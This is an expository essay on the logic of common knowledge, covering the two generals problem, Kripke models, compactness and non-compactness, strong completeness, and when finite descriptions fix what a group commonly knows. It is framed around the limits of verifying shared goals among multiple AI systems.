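# Finite checks and the limits of verifying common knowledge among multiple AI systems

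## What is common knowledge, and what is a finite check?

A fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Mutual knowledge is weaker. It requires only that everyone know the fact, not that anyone know that the others do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) illustrates the difference with a class whose students all arrive knowing that the instructor will be late. Each may think that she alone knows. Once one of them says it aloud, it becomes common knowledge.

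David Hume argued in 1740 that people who coordinate must know what to expect of one another, but the modern concept of common knowledge dates from the late 1960s. The sociologist Morris Friedell gave the first mathematical analysis in a 1967 technical report, which he published in 1969. Also in 1969, the philosopher David Lewis named the idea and gave it its first full philosophical treatment in his book *Convention*. Robert Aumann restated it in 1976 in the set-theoretic form that economists adopted. *Common Knowledge, Regained* (2023) credits John McCarthy with showing in 1978 why the idea matters to artificial intelligence, and Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses with showing why it matters to distributed systems, in which separate processors work on one task and communicate by messages.

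### Two generals

In *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, Halpern and Moses (1990) use a puzzle that the computer scientist Jim Gray posed in 1978 to examine what two agents must know about each other before they can act together. Two divisions of an army are camped on two hills, with the enemy in the valley between them. They will win if both attack at once, but a division that attacks alone will lose. The generals can communicate only through a messenger, who may get lost or be captured, and neither general will attack unless he is sure that the other will.

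Suppose general A sends general B a message to attack at dawn, and the messenger gets through. B now knows the plan, but A does not know that B knows it and will not attack without that assurance, so B sends the messenger back with a confirmation. If the messenger gets through again, A knows that B knows the plan. But B cannot tell whether his confirmation arrived, and he knows that A will not attack without it. Each delivered message adds at most one level of knowledge, and the sender of the last message never knows whether it arrived.

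Halpern and Moses prove that under a correct protocol, one that guarantees that the generals attack together or not at all, whenever the generals attack, it is common knowledge that they are attacking. A general can act only on his own history, which is what he started with and what he has observed since. If A attacks with a certain history, he attacks in every course of events that would have given him the same history, and because the protocol is correct, B attacks in all of those as well. So A knows that both are attacking, and by the same reasoning so does B. "Both attack" therefore implies "everyone knows that both attack". This implication holds in every possible course of events, so everyone knows it too. It follows that everyone knows that everyone knows that both attack, and so on through every level.

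Many joint tasks require less than common knowledge. In a well-known puzzle, a father tells his children that at least one of them has mud on their forehead, then repeatedly asks whether any of them can prove that they are muddy. Halpern and Moses show that when k children are muddy, those children can work out that they are muddy if the father's fact is known to depth k, but not if it is known only to depth k−1. Games have similar thresholds. *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief* (van Ditmarsch, Halpern and colleagues, 2015) analyses a short two-player game whose outcome depends only on the players being rational and on two levels of knowledge that they are rational. Longer versions of the game need more levels. The generals' case is so demanding because no finite number of levels is enough.

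### States, and what an agent knows in them

Logicians define knowledge and common knowledge precisely using a Kripke model. The model has a set of states, each of which is one complete way things could be, including what every agent has observed. For each agent, a relation links each state to all the states the agent considers possible when in it. The model also specifies which basic facts hold in each state. Agent A knows p in a given state, written K_A p, if p is true in every state that A considers possible there. "Everyone knows p", written E p, means that K_i p holds for every agent i in the group. E^k p is E applied k times to p, so E^2 p means that everyone knows that everyone knows p. Common knowledge of p, written C p, means that E^k p holds for every k.

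If the generals' first exchange ends with B's reply, there are three possible states. Suppose both generals know that A was to send the plan at nightfall and that B was to reply if it arrived, and that enough time has now passed for any reply to reach A. In the state *lost*, the plan never reached B. In *received*, the plan reached B but the reply never reached A. In *acknowledged*, both messages arrived. A has heard nothing in either *lost* or *received*, so A cannot tell those two apart. B has the plan in both *received* and *acknowledged*, and cannot tell those two apart. Let p be "B has the plan" and q be "no reply arrives unless the plan did".

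| Formula | lost | received | acknowledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | false | true | true |
| K_A p | false | false | true |
| K_B p | false | true | true |
| E p | false | false | true |
| E^2 p | false | false | false |
| C p | false | false | false |
| C q | true | true | true |

In the last column, everything has gone well. Both generals know p, and A also knows that they both know it. B does not know that they both know p, because as far as B can tell, the state could be *received*, in which A does not know p. So E^2 p fails, and therefore C p fails too.

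One can tell from the diagram whether C p holds without checking each level separately. E p holds in a state when p is true in all states one step away along either agent's relation, E^2 p when p is true in all states two steps away, and so on. C p therefore holds exactly when no chain of steps, along any mix of the two agents' relations, leads to a state where p is false. C p fails in *acknowledged* because B's relation leads to *received*, and from there A's relation leads to *lost*, where p is false.

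The textbook chapter *Epistemic Logic* does the same for three children, of whom the first and third are muddy. The model has eight states, one for each distribution of mud. Every child sees at least one muddy forehead, so everyone knows that someone is muddy. This is not yet common knowledge, because the state in which all are clean is two steps from the actual one. A public announcement that someone is muddy deletes that state, so no chain can reach it, and what every child already knew becomes common knowledge.

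The fact q is common knowledge for a different reason: it is true in every state of the model. Halpern and Moses observe that any such fact is common knowledge, even among processors that cannot distinguish any states from one another. Here, the modeller has built the whole arrangement about who was to write to whom into every state, so the agents commonly know it. If B doubted whether A had been told to expect a reply, the model would need more states, and C q might fail.

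On Halpern and Moses's definition of K, a processor knows whatever is true in all the situations that would look the same to it, whether or not it has computed any of this or could. K therefore doesn't describe anything going on inside the agent. The *Epistemic Logic* chapter adds that such agents know every logical truth and every consequence of what they know, which no real agent does. This bears on an old objection to common knowledge, that finite minds cannot hold infinitely many thoughts about each other. Lewis answered that the levels consist of reasons to believe, which an agent can have without going through them. I think machines or people can have common knowledge only if some answer of this kind is right.

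Belief, written B_A p, has the same definition as knowledge except that the actual state need not be among those the agent considers possible, so beliefs can be false. (Lewis's own account was about belief, and he later called the term "common knowledge" unfortunate because nothing guarantees that what people hold in common in this way is true.) In the three-state model, suppose A assumes that its own messages always arrive, and B is aware of this. A then considers only *received* possible, whether the actual state is *lost* or *received*. In *received*, every chain of steps now stays among states where p is true, so p is common belief, even though no further message was sent and A's assumption is unfounded. In *lost*, A falsely believes both that p is true and that p is common belief.

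### Two definitions that agree

The definition of C by levels is an infinite conjunction: E p, and E^2 p, and E^3 p, without end. Since formulas are finite, it is no formula of the ordinary language of knowledge, which is why logicians add C as a symbol of its own. The other standard definition is circular in appearance. It takes common knowledge of p to be a condition X that satisfies the equation

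X = E(p and X),

so that X holds exactly when everyone knows both p and X itself. The equation can have several solutions. A contradiction, which holds in no state, always solves it when E stands for knowledge. Common knowledge is the greatest solution, the one that holds in the most states.

In a Kripke model, the two definitions pick out the same states. The proof first shows that the infinite conjunction solves the equation. An agent knows a conjunction, even an infinite one, exactly when it knows each part, because knowing something means that it is true in every state the agent considers possible. So "everyone knows p and all the levels" is equivalent to E p together with E^2 p, E^3 p and the rest, which is the conjunction we started from. The proof then shows that no solution is larger. If X satisfies the equation and holds in some state, then p and X are both true in every state that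 any agent considers possible from there. Since X is true in those states, both are true after another step, and so on along every chain. So p holds in every reachable state, which is C p.

The equation can also be solved by repeated substitution on the generals' model. If X is all three states, "everyone knows p and X" holds only in *acknowledged*. Substituting that one state for X gives the empty set, because B never knows that the state is *acknowledged*. Substituting the empty set gives the empty set again, so the search stops there. For q, the search stops after the first substitution, which returns all three states.

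Outside Kripke models, the infinite and circular definitions of common knowledge may not agree. The logician Jon Barwise, who made the circular definition precise in the late 1980s, gave examples that satisfy every finite level but do not solve its equation. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports later proofs that the definitions coincide under the usual axioms of knowledge. When Halpern and Moses allow an arbitrary rule for assigning beliefs to processors, they drop the infinite conjunction and define C by the equation.

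### Shared goals and mutual expectations

Let g be the statement "each agent pursues G". A claim that several agents share a goal could mean g, E g or C g, each stronger than the last. If only g is true, the agents have the same goal, but each may suspect the others of having a different one. If E g is true, each agent knows that the others pursue G, but A may still think that B distrusts A. C g rules out suspicion at every level, so no chain of "A considers it possible that B considers it possible that..." ends in a state where some agent pursues something else. When people speak of a shared goal, they often mean only g, but the reassurance they want from it may require C g.

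Expectations nest in the same way. The economist Thomas Schelling described a couple who lose each other in a department store. Each should go where the other will go, which depends on where the other expects the first to go, and so on. With a single layer of expectation, A believes that B will do b, and B believes that A will do a. Lewis thought a convention needed more than this. Suppose both go to the second floor because each thinks the other is an automaton that always goes there. They meet, and each was right about what the other would do but wrong about why. A full mutual expectation is therefore common knowledge (C), or common belief, that A does a and B does b. Lewis also wanted common knowledge of the agents' preferences.

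The logic treats g as a basic fact, and the modeller has to specify whether it is true in each state. How to tell whether a given system pursues G is a separate problem that no theorem about C will solve. For agents that interact indefinitely, "pursues G" is also ambiguous, because it could be a claim about the present moment or about everything the agent will ever do.

### What a finite check can be

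C p requires infinitely many conditions to hold, but any check has to end. Whether that is a problem depends on what the checker is given and what the check is supposed to establish.

Logicians make part of this precise with the notion of compactness. A set of statements is satisfiable if some state of some model makes all of them true. A logic is compact if a set of statements is satisfiable whenever every finite part of it is. Equivalently, in a logic with ordinary negation, anything that follows from infinitely many premises already follows from finitely many of them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Compactness Theorem* gives a plain English example of how this can fail. From "there is at least one planet", "there are at least two planets" and so on for every number, it seems to follow that there are infinitely many planets, but this doesn't follow from any finite number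 of those premises. The logic of K is compact, but adding C makes it non-compact, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-definability of distributed and common knowledge* shows.

Whether a logic is compact determines what proofs can do with infinitely many premises. A proof system is sound if it never leads from truths to a falsehood. It is complete, or weakly complete, if it proves every formula that is true in all states of all models. It is strongly complete if it also derives, from any set of premises, even an infinite one, everything that follows from them. Ågotnes and Walicki note in *Strongly Complete Axiomatizations of “Knowing At Most” in Standard Syntactic Assignments* that a weakly complete logic has a sound and strongly complete system with finite proofs if and only if it is compact. A finite proof can use only finitely many premises, so it cannot establish a conclusion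 that needs infinitely many. If finitely many always suffice, one can write them and the conclusion as a single "if... then" formula, which a weakly complete system proves.

None of this rules out a finite proof of C p. The argument about the generals' attack was such a proof, and it didn't list the levels. It started from a general premise about the protocol: if both generals attack, everyone knows that they do. Halpern and Moses give a rule of inference that derives common knowledge from such a premise in one step. A proof of this kind is a finite derivation from finitely many assumptions about how a system works, and it establishes common knowledge only if those assumptions hold.

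An algorithm needs a searchable description of the system. Given the three-state model and the state *acknowledged*, a program can follow both agents' relations from that state, mark each state it reaches, stop when it finds no new ones, and report whether p failed in any of them. Computer scientists call this sort of procedure model checking. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues mention its use on a railway crossing, where the train, the gate and a controller exchange signals and the program must verify that the train is never at the crossing while the gate is up. The crossing may operate for years, but the program examines a finite description of it. A system that runs forever and keeps a record of everything has no finite list of states to mark, and whether an algorithm can still decide the question depends on the details.

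Suppose a tester who has only observations watches the generals on a night when both messages get through. Her record is complete and shows nothing wrong. Common knowledge still fails because of *received* and *lost*, two states that did not occur but that the generals' information does not rule out. A hundred more such nights would give her good evidence about the messenger. She could infer from them what B can rule out only if she also assumed something about what B has seen of those nights and how B reasons from it.

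## Why is individual belief compact and common knowledge not?

The logic of individual knowledge and belief has a K operator for each agent and lets these operators nest to any finite depth, so "A knows that B knows that A knows p" is one of its formulas. E^k p is also a formula for any particular k, because in a finite group "everyone knows" abbreviates a finite conjunction. The logic lacks only the common knowledge operator, C. The proofs below use K, but they work equally well for belief.

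### Translating knowledge into first-order logic

The logic of K inherits its compactness from first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some". A first-order sentence is about a collection of objects, their properties and the relations between them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the compactness of this logic as closely related to its completeness. First-order logic has a sound and strongly complete system with finite proofs. Any logic with such a system is compact, because a finite proof uses only finitely many premises.

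To carry this over to K, let the objects be states. For each basic fact p there is a property P, which a state has when p is true in it. For each agent there is a relation, so that R_A(x, y) means that A considers y possible in x. The formula p then becomes P(x), where x stands for the state in question, and "not" and "and" stay as they are. K_A p becomes

for every y, if R_A(x, y), then P(y).

Nested operators bring in further states. K_A K_B p becomes

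for every y, if R_A(x, y), then for every z, if R_B(y, z), then P(z).

The translation only writes out the definition of K, so a formula is true in a state of a Kripke model exactly when its translation is true of that state.

Suppose every finite part of an infinite set of K-formulas is satisfiable. We translate all the formulas into first-order logic, using the same name, c, for the state they are about. Every finite part of the translated set has a first-order model, which is the Kripke model that satisfied the original formulas, with c naming the state where those formulas are true. First-order logic is compact, so the whole translated set has a model too. This model is a collection of objects with properties and relations. If we treat the objects as states, it is a Kripke model, and every formula in the original set is true in the state c.

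There is one gap in the argument. Not every relation is suitable for representing knowledge, and the model that first-order compactness provides might contain an unsuitable one. The textbook chapter *Completeness and Complexity* pairs the usual conditions on the relations with the principles they correspond to:

| Principle | Name of the condition | Condition on A's relation R |
|---|---|---|
| What A knows is true | reflexive | R(x, x) for every x |
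| If A knows p, A knows that it knows p | transitive | if R(x, y) and R(y, z), then R(x, z) |
| If A does not know p, A knows that it does not | Euclidean | if R(x, y) and R(x, z), then R(y, z) |
| A never believes a contradiction | serial | for every x there is a y with R(x, y) |

The strongest notion of knowledge in common use obeys all four principles. The usual notion of belief drops only the requirement that beliefs be true. Each condition is a first-order sentence, so we can add it to the translated set for every agent. The finite parts still have models, because the Kripke models we began with met the conditions. Any model of the whole set must now meet them too. The argument would fail if the logic needed a condition that first-order sentences cannot express, as provability logic does.

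### A line of states

C has no obvious translation of this kind. C p holds when no finite chain of steps leads to a state where p is false. For any particular number of steps there is a first-order sentence that rules out chains of that length, but ruling out chains of every finite length seems to take infinitely many sentences. To prove that the difficulty is real, consider this set:

not C p, E p, E^2 p, E^3 p, and so on for every k.

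No state satisfies the whole set, because C p means that every E^k p holds. But a finite part of the set contains only finitely many levels, so any state in which p is mutual knowledge up to the highest of those levels, but not common knowledge, satisfies it.

Consider a model with states 0 to N in a line. Agent A cannot tell 0 from 1, 2 from 3, and so on, and agent B cannot tell 1 from 2, 3 from 4, and so on. Each agent can tell every other pair of states apart, and p is false only in state N. A step along either agent's relation moves at most one place, so k steps from state 0 lead no further than state k. E^k p therefore holds in state 0 for every k below N. But N steps that alternate between A's and B's relations lead to state N, so E^N p fails in state 0, and therefore C p does too.

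With N = 4, A confuses 0 with 1 and 2 with 3, and B confuses 1 with 2 and 3 with 4:

| Formula | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | true | true | true | true | false |
| E p | true | true | true | false | false |
| E^2 p | true | true | false | false | false |
| E^3 p | true | false | false | false | false |
| E^4 p | false | false | false | false | false |
| C p | false | false | false | false | false |

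Each row down to E^4 p follows from the one above it. Every state is linked to its neighbours by one agent or the other, so "everyone knows" is true in a state only if the row above has "true" there and in the neighbouring states. Each row is therefore true in one fewer state than the row above. In state 0, B is sure that the state is 0, so B knows that E^3 p holds. A is not sure that the state is 0, because A considers state 1 possible. In state 1, B would consider state 2 possible; in state 2, A would consider state 3 possible; and in state 3, B would consider state 4 possible, where p is false. Of the sixteen ways to put four K operators in front of p, only K_A K_B K_A K_B p is false in state 0.

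This is the generals' problem again, with four messages instead of two. B writes first, each general answers every message he receives, and p is "A has the plan". In state 4 the first message never arrives, in state 3 only the first arrives, and so on down to state 0, where all four arrive. A longer exchange would add more states to the line.

If the highest level in a finite part of the set is E^m p, a line with N = m + 1 satisfies that part in state 0. So every finite part has a model but the whole set has none, which means the logic with C is not compact. The relations in these models satisfy all four conditions in the table of principles, so compactness fails even for agents who reason well about their own knowledge.

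An infinitely long line does not satisfy the whole set. It has no last state, so p is true at every state and C p holds. Adding a state beyond all the numbered ones, in which p is false, makes no difference, because no finite chain reaches it from 0. First-order compactness can supply a state at which p is false and which is more than k steps away for every k, but C p fails only if p is false at a state some finite number of steps away.

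### C is not an abbreviation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses compactness to show that C cannot be defined using K operators. Suppose a formula D, built from p and K operators, were true in exactly the states where C p is. Replacing "not C p" with "not D" in the set above would then put every formula in the language of K. Every finite part of the set would still be satisfiable and the whole set would still not be, which is impossible because the logic of K is compact.

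The line of states also gives a more direct argument. If D nests its K operators at most d deep, its truth value in a state depends only on what is true within d steps of that state. On a line with N greater than d, whether p is false in state N affects the truth value of C p in state 0 but not that of D.

C p is equivalent to an infinite set of K-formulas, its levels E^k p, but the failure of C p is not equivalent to any set of K-formulas, finite or infinite. If it were, we could add all the levels to that set. Every finite part of the combined set would then be true in state 0 of some line, but the whole set could not be true in any state, which would contradict compactness. In any given state where C p fails, one false E^k p is enough to show the failure, but k can be arbitrarily large.

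Suppose an auditor wants to establish C g, common knowledge that each agent pursues the goal G, and verifies E^k g for every k up to 100. These statements are all true in state 0 of a line with N = 101, but C g is false there because a chain of 101 steps leads to a state in which some agent pursues something else. Continuing to depth 1,000 would rule out that line but not lines with N above 1,000.

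### What finite proofs miss

Because the logic with C is not compact, no sound system of finite proofs is strongly complete for it. C p follows from all its levels together, but a finite proof can use only the levels up to some E^m p. In state 0 of the line with N = m + 1, those levels are all true and C p is false, so a sound system cannot prove C p from them. This does not affect proofs that start from a general premise about how the system works, like the one about the generals' attack.

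*Epistemic Logic over Similarity Graphs* (2023) finds the same division across sixteen axiom systems. The eight without common knowledge are strongly complete, and the eight with it are only weakly complete.

*Completeness and Complexity* proves completeness differently for K and for C. For K, it builds a single model with a state for each maximal consistent set of formulas (a set from which no contradiction is provable, but from which one would be if any other formula were added). An infinite set counts as consistent if all its finite subsets are. This construction fails for C because the set containing "not C p" and all the levels would be consistent by this standard, so the model would need a state in which all of them were true, and no such state can exist. For C, the chapter therefore takes one formula at a time and builds a finite model from finitely many related formulas, which proves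 only weak completeness.

Logicians can recover strong completeness by allowing infinite proofs. In *A First-Order Logic for Reasoning about Knowledge and Probability*, Tomović, Ognjanović and Doder (2019) keep every formula finite but use rules of inference that take infinitely many premises. One such rule can derive C p from all its levels. These rules correctly describe what follows from what, but nobody could check such a proof line by line. The paper also reports Frank Wolter's proof that no finitary system is even weakly complete for languages that combine C with quantifiers over individuals ("every message", "some agent").

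### Where the slogan fails

"Individual belief is compact, common knowledge is not" is a good summary of these results, but whether compactness first fails when a second agent is added, as the summary suggests, depends on what the agents are like.

For a single agent, E p is K p, and C p means that the agent knows p, knows that it knows p, and so on. If the agent is introspective, so that knowing p implies knowing that it knows p, then K p implies all the higher levels. *Completeness and Complexity* notes that common knowledge then reduces to knowledge. We can replace C with K in every formula, and the logic remains compact. The same holds for an introspective agent's beliefs.

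Compactness can fail even with a single agent if that agent is not introspective. Suppose the agent is a sensor that cannot distinguish temperatures one degree apart. At 20 degrees it considers 19, 20 and 21 possible, so it knows that the temperature is below 25. It also knows that it knows this, and so on through four levels. The fifth level fails because five one-degree steps lead from 20 to 25. Raising the limit above 25 can make any finite number of levels true while C p remains false. The temperatures have the same structure as the line of states, but with one agent instead of two.

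So common knowledge is not compact when chains of steps can lead to places that no single step reaches. Introspection prevents this within one agent, but not between agents, because it makes each agent's own relation transitive, which turns any chain of that agent's steps into a single step. In the line, A's and B's relations are both transitive. A links 0 with 1 and B links 1 with 2, but neither links 0 with 2.

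Compactness can also fail without any nesting at all. Suppose the language lets us state the probability that one agent assigns to p, and consider the set containing

"the probability of p is at least 1/2 − 1/n", for every n from 2 upwards, and "the probability of p is below 1/2".

Any finite part of the set is satisfiable. If the largest n in it is 100, a probability of 0.49 satisfies every statement in that part. But no probability satisfies the whole set, because any number below 1/2 is also below 1/2 − 1/n once n is large enough. Tomović and colleagues present a similar set alongside the one for common knowledge. In theirs, the probability of a statement is at least 1 − 1/n for every n but is not 1. As with common knowledge, it follows that no sound system of finite proofs is strongly complete for graded belief.

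The example depends on degrees of belief being real numbers. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how the compactness of first-order logic yields number systems with infinitesimals, which are greater than zero but smaller than 1/n for every n. If a degree of belief could be 1/2 minus an infinitesimal, the whole set would be satisfiable. The example also stops being a counterexample to compactness if the agent has only finitely many degrees of belief. For an agent that assigns probabilities in whole percentages, "at least 1/2 − 1/101" and "below 1/2" already contradict each other. Replacing knowledge with high probability therefore does not by itself make a logic compact, because compactness also depends on how finely the agent can grade its beliefs.

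### Common belief among imperfect reasoners

Lismont and Mongin (2003), in *Strong Completeness Theorems for Weak Logics of Common Belief*, ask whether common belief requires agents who reason as perfectly as those in a Kripke model. They replace each agent's relation between states with a mapping from each event (a set of states) to the set of states in which the agent believes it. An agent who believes a statement must still believe any logically equivalent statement, but need not believe every logical truth or the conjunction of two things it believes.

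The agents do need to draw some conclusions. An event is self-evident if everyone believes it whenever it occurs (Lismont and Mongin call it "belief closed"). If a self-evident event X implies Y, then whenever everyone believes X, everyone must also believe Y. Lismont and Mongin call this condition quasi-monotonicity. It doesn't apply when X is not self-evident, so an agent may believe that the attack is at dawn from the east without believing that it is at dawn.

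Lismont and Mongin define common belief through self-evident events instead of levels. On one of their three definitions, p is common belief in a state if everyone there believes some self-evident event that implies p. In a Kripke model, this definition agrees with the one based on levels. With weaker reasoners it may not, and then "not C p" can be true together with E p, E^2 p and so on. The standard counterexample to compactness fails in that case, because it depends on those formulas having no model in common. Since there might be other counterexamples, Lismont and Mongin treat this only as a hint of compactness. They then prove that on each of their three definitions, common belief has a sound and strongly complete system with finite proofs, and is therefore compact.

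An infinite line of states with one extra state shows how all the levels can hold without common knowledge. The numbering now starts from the other end, so p is false only in state 0, and the line goes on forever. As before, A confuses 0 with 1, 2 with 3 and so on, and B confuses 1 with 2, 3 with 4 and so on. The extra state is called *limit*, and p is true in it. Each agent knows a statement in *limit* if the statement is true in *limit* and in all but finitely many of the numbered states.

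In state n, E^k p holds for every k below n. So each E^k p is false in only finitely many numbered states, those from 0 to k, and therefore holds in *limit*. For C p to hold there too, everyone in *limit* would have to know some self-evident event that implies p, and that event would include almost all of the numbered states. But a self-evident event that includes one numbered state also includes its neighbours, and so includes every state down to state 0, where p is false. So p is not common knowledge in *limit*, even though every finite level of mutual knowledge holds there.

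In *limit*, the agents know each level but do not know all of them together. "E^k p holds for every k" is true only in *limit*, and the agents there cannot rule out the numbered states. If we added a further level after all the finite ones, "everyone knows that all the finite levels hold", it would fail there. Heifetz's *Common belief in monotonic epistemic logic* (1996) makes the general point that, for agents whose beliefs are only required to be monotonic (if X implies Y, whoever believes X believes Y), a definition of common belief by levels may have to continue into the transfinite.

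The agents in *limit* reason much better than Lismont and Mongin's agents need to. Everything they know is true, they know that they know it, and they know whatever follows from any finite number of things they know. This casts doubt on Lismont and Mongin's view that strong completeness is possible only if one keeps such idealisations to a minimum. Shamkanov (2021), in *On algebraic and topological semantics of the modal logic of common knowledge*, proves that a standard axiom system for common knowledge among introspective agents is strongly complete for topological models, but not for Kripke models. In a topological model, each agent has a family of "open" sets of states, and knows p in a state if some open set contains that state and lies entirely within p. The overlap of two open sets is open, but the overlap of infinitely many need not be. Common knowledge of p, as Diéguez and Fernández-Duque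 (2026) formulate it in *Common Knowledge Always, Forever*, requires a single set that contains the state, lies within p and is open for every agent. The line with *limit* added is a topological model.

Diéguez and Férnandez-Duque show that any formula with a topological model of this sort also has a finite Kripke model, so no single formula distinguishes the two kinds of model. The difference appears only when infinitely many formulas must be true together. With quantifiers, the choice of models can matter more. *Neighborhood and algebraic models for predicate modal logics with ω-rules* (2025) presents a common knowledge logic that is complete for neighbourhood models, which generalise topological ones, but incomplete for Kripke models. Shamkanov's result covers infinitely many premises only when they are true in one state. When they hold throughout a model, as the rules of a protocol might,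 he too needs infinite proofs.

Lismont and Mongin obtain compactness by weakening their agents' reasoning. The agents may fail to believe an obvious consequence of what they believe, and even a logical truth need not be common belief among them. Lismont and Mongin consider this closer to how people think, and conclude that common belief is less demanding than it first seems. They leave open whether plain monotonicity would also allow compactness. Neither their theorem nor Shamkanov's helps an auditor who checks one level after another. In a Kripke model, all the levels together establish C p, although no finite number of them does. In these weaker models, C p can be false even when every level in the infinite list is true, and the logic is compact because C p no longer follows from its levels.

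In Halpern and Moses's models, a processor that knows each of infinitely many statements also knows all of them together. Nothing like *limit* can therefore occur, and the non-compactness of common knowledge applies in full.

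## Does a finite description fix what a group commonly knows?

Whether a logic is compact is a separate question from whether finitely many statements can say everything about who knows what. With two agents, the logic of K is compact, but no finite set of its sentences is a complete description. Adding C makes the logic non-compact but allows some finite descriptions to be complete.

I will say that two states represent the same situation if the same formulas of the logic of K are true in both. A description is complete if it fits only one situation. Unless I say otherwise, the agents are fully introspective: what they know is true, and they know what they know and what they do not know.

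### Counting one agent's situations

Take one agent and n atomic facts. The facts can combine in 2^n ways. The agent considers some set of these combinations possible, and since it knows only truths, the actual combination is in the set. Each of the other 2^n − 1 combinations may or may not be. That makes

2^n × 2^(2^n − 1)

situations. For a single fact p there are four: p is true or false, and the agent knows which or does not. Two facts give 32 situations, and five give about 69 billion.

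Nothing else can vary because the agent is introspective, meaning that in every state it considers possible, it considers the same set of states possible. Whether it knows that it knows p therefore depends only on whether it knows p, and longer nestings reduce in the same way. This lets one long sentence describe the situation completely, by giving the actual facts and saying which combinations the agent considers possible and which it has ruled out. For belief there are slightly more situations, six with one fact, because the set of combinations the agent considers possible may omit the actual one as long as the set isn't empty.

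The result requires a finite vocabulary. If the facts are "it rains on day 1", "it rains on day 2" and so on forever, describing the weather can take infinitely many sentences, even without describing what anyone knows about it. The result also requires introspection. Without it, one agent and one fact can produce infinitely many situations. The sensor that cannot distinguish temperatures one degree apart, for example, is in a different situation at 24 degrees, 23 degrees, 22 degrees and so on, because each degree lower adds one level of knowledge that the temperature is below 25.

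### What a second agent adds

In the line of states, each step away from the state where p is false adds a level of mutual knowledge. The line can have any length, so two introspective agents and one fact allow infinitely many situations. What A knows about B's knowledge is new information, and so is what B knows about A's knowledge of it.

We can count the situations that formulas of a given depth distinguish. At depth 1, p is true or false, A knows which or does not, and so does B, which makes eight. At depth 2 we also ask what each agent thinks the other knows. If A knows whether p is true, A is either certain or uncertain about whether B knows, which is two options. If A does not know whether p is true, there are six. For the actual value of p, A must allow for B's actual condition and may or may not allow for the other one. For the opposite value, A may think that B would know, that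 B would not, or that either is possible. So there are 2 + 6 = 8 variants for A, another 8 for B, and two values of p:

| Depth of nesting | One agent, one fact | Two agents, one fact |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 4 | 8 |
| 2 | 4 | 128 |

Simon (2018), in *Locally finite knowledge structures*, notes that with finitely many facts and agents, the number of possibilities is finite at every depth. A finite description can thus settle everything up to any chosen depth, such as 100. But a whole situation is an endless series of such refinements. Simon (2018), in *The Common Knowledge of Formula Exclusion*, cites a proof by Fagin, Halpern and Vardi that, with two or more agents, the situations form a Cantor set. This means that for every situation and any chosen depth, uncountably many other situations agree with it to that depth. Any sentence of the logic of K that is true in one situation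 is therefore true in uncountably many.

A finite description that uses the common-knowledge operator C can settle every level of the series. *Towards Syntactic Epistemic Logic* (Artemov, 2022) shows that, for two agents and a single atomic fact p, "p is common knowledge" is a complete description, while "everyone knows p" is not, because it leaves open whether B knows that A knows p. When the assumptions are themselves common knowledge, everyone knows whatever follows from them, so each further K-formula is either provable or refutable. Economists often rely on this. *Finite-Order Implications of Any Equilibrium* (Weinstein and Yildiz, 2004) uses the name "closing assumptions" for the common-knowledge assumptions that let first- or second-order beliefs determine all the higher ones.

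But C cannot do this for every situation. One can list all the finite sentences in order, including those that use C, but the situations are uncountable and no list can include them all, so most situations have no complete finite description.

### Which finite lists are enough

Each situation has a structure, which consists of all the situations that chains of steps can reach from it and the agents' relations between them. The group commonly knows whatever is true throughout the structure. The full list of commonly known formulas does not always identify the structure. Simon (1999), in *The difference between common knowledge of formulas and sets*, proves that each such list belongs either to exactly one structure or to uncountably many. When two or more agents commonly know only logical truths, there are uncountably many. Allowing C inside the formulas makes no difference, since "the group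 commonly knows f" is true either everywhere in a structure or nowhere in it.

Simon's later theorem covers lists with a finite basis, meaning that common knowledge of finitely many formulas on the list implies common knowledge of the rest. Simon proves that such a list either fixes a single finite structure or belongs to uncountably many structures. In the second case, there are uncountably many structures in which every agent considers only finitely many situations possible, and uncountably many others in which some agents consider uncountably many possible.

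For example, suppose A and B commonly know that A knows whether p is true and that B does not. This fixes a structure with two situations, one where p is true and one where it is false, which A can tell apart and B cannot. If we drop the part about B, the agents commonly know only that A knows whether p is true, and what follows from that. B may or may not know whether p is true, A may or may not know which, and the uncertainty can continue along chains of any length. By Simon's theorem, the description now fits uncountably many structures. The theorem rules out any other kind of outcome, such as a finite basis that leaves exactly three structures or fixes a single infinite one.

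(Commonly known premises can also leave open what else is common knowledge. If both agents commonly know that each of them knows whether p is true, then either p or its negation is common knowledge, but the premise does not say which. Adding the truth value of p settles it.)

Simon draws a corollary that applies to the generals. If a structure contains infinitely many situations but there is a fixed limit on how many any agent considers possible, no finite basis exists. If the generals' exchange continues without limit, the line of states has a first state, where p is false, and no last one. Each general considers at most two states possible. Any finite list of formulas that are common knowledge on this line has some greatest depth d. A long enough finite line with p false at both ends looks the same as the infinite one to depth d from every state, so everything on the list is common knowledge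 there too. But in the middle of the finite line, some general knows that no state is further from an end, which never happens on the infinite line.

The English sentence "Each general answers every message he receives" describes this exchange because it is about messages and the order in which the generals send them. The formulas can mention only p and who knows it. A short program can likewise produce a structure that no finite list of statements about knowledge would identify.

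In *Finitary S5-Theories*, Son, Pontelli and colleagues (2014) look for finite descriptions that a planning program for several agents could start from. Besides plain facts about the actual state, a description may contain three kinds of statement, each of which must be common knowledge: that an agent knows φ, that it knows whether φ, or that it does not know whether φ. Here φ is any statement without K. If the description settles which of these holds for every agent and every clause that mentions each atomic fact once, it has only finitely many models up to equivalence. These models have at most 2^n states for n facts and differ only in which state is the actual one. The muddy children puzzle meets this condition. However, the description has to settle 2^n clauses for each agent, which is a large number.

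### Finite information in each agent

A group can lack a finite description even if each member's information is finite. Samet (1990), in *Ignoring ignorance and Agreeing to Disagree*, calls an agent's knowledge finitely generated if, in each state, the agent knows some finite set of facts such that whenever it knows them, it also knows everything else it knows in that state. Samet assumes this because learning from experience takes effort, so what an agent learns that way should be finite, and rules of deduction supply the rest. Knowledge is always finitely generated when there are finitely many states. When it is finitely generated, each agent has at most countably many different bodies of information.

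On the infinite line, A's knowledge meets Samet's condition in every state. A knows that the state is one of two neighbours, and everything else it knows follows from that fact and the model. The group's common knowledge still has no finite basis.

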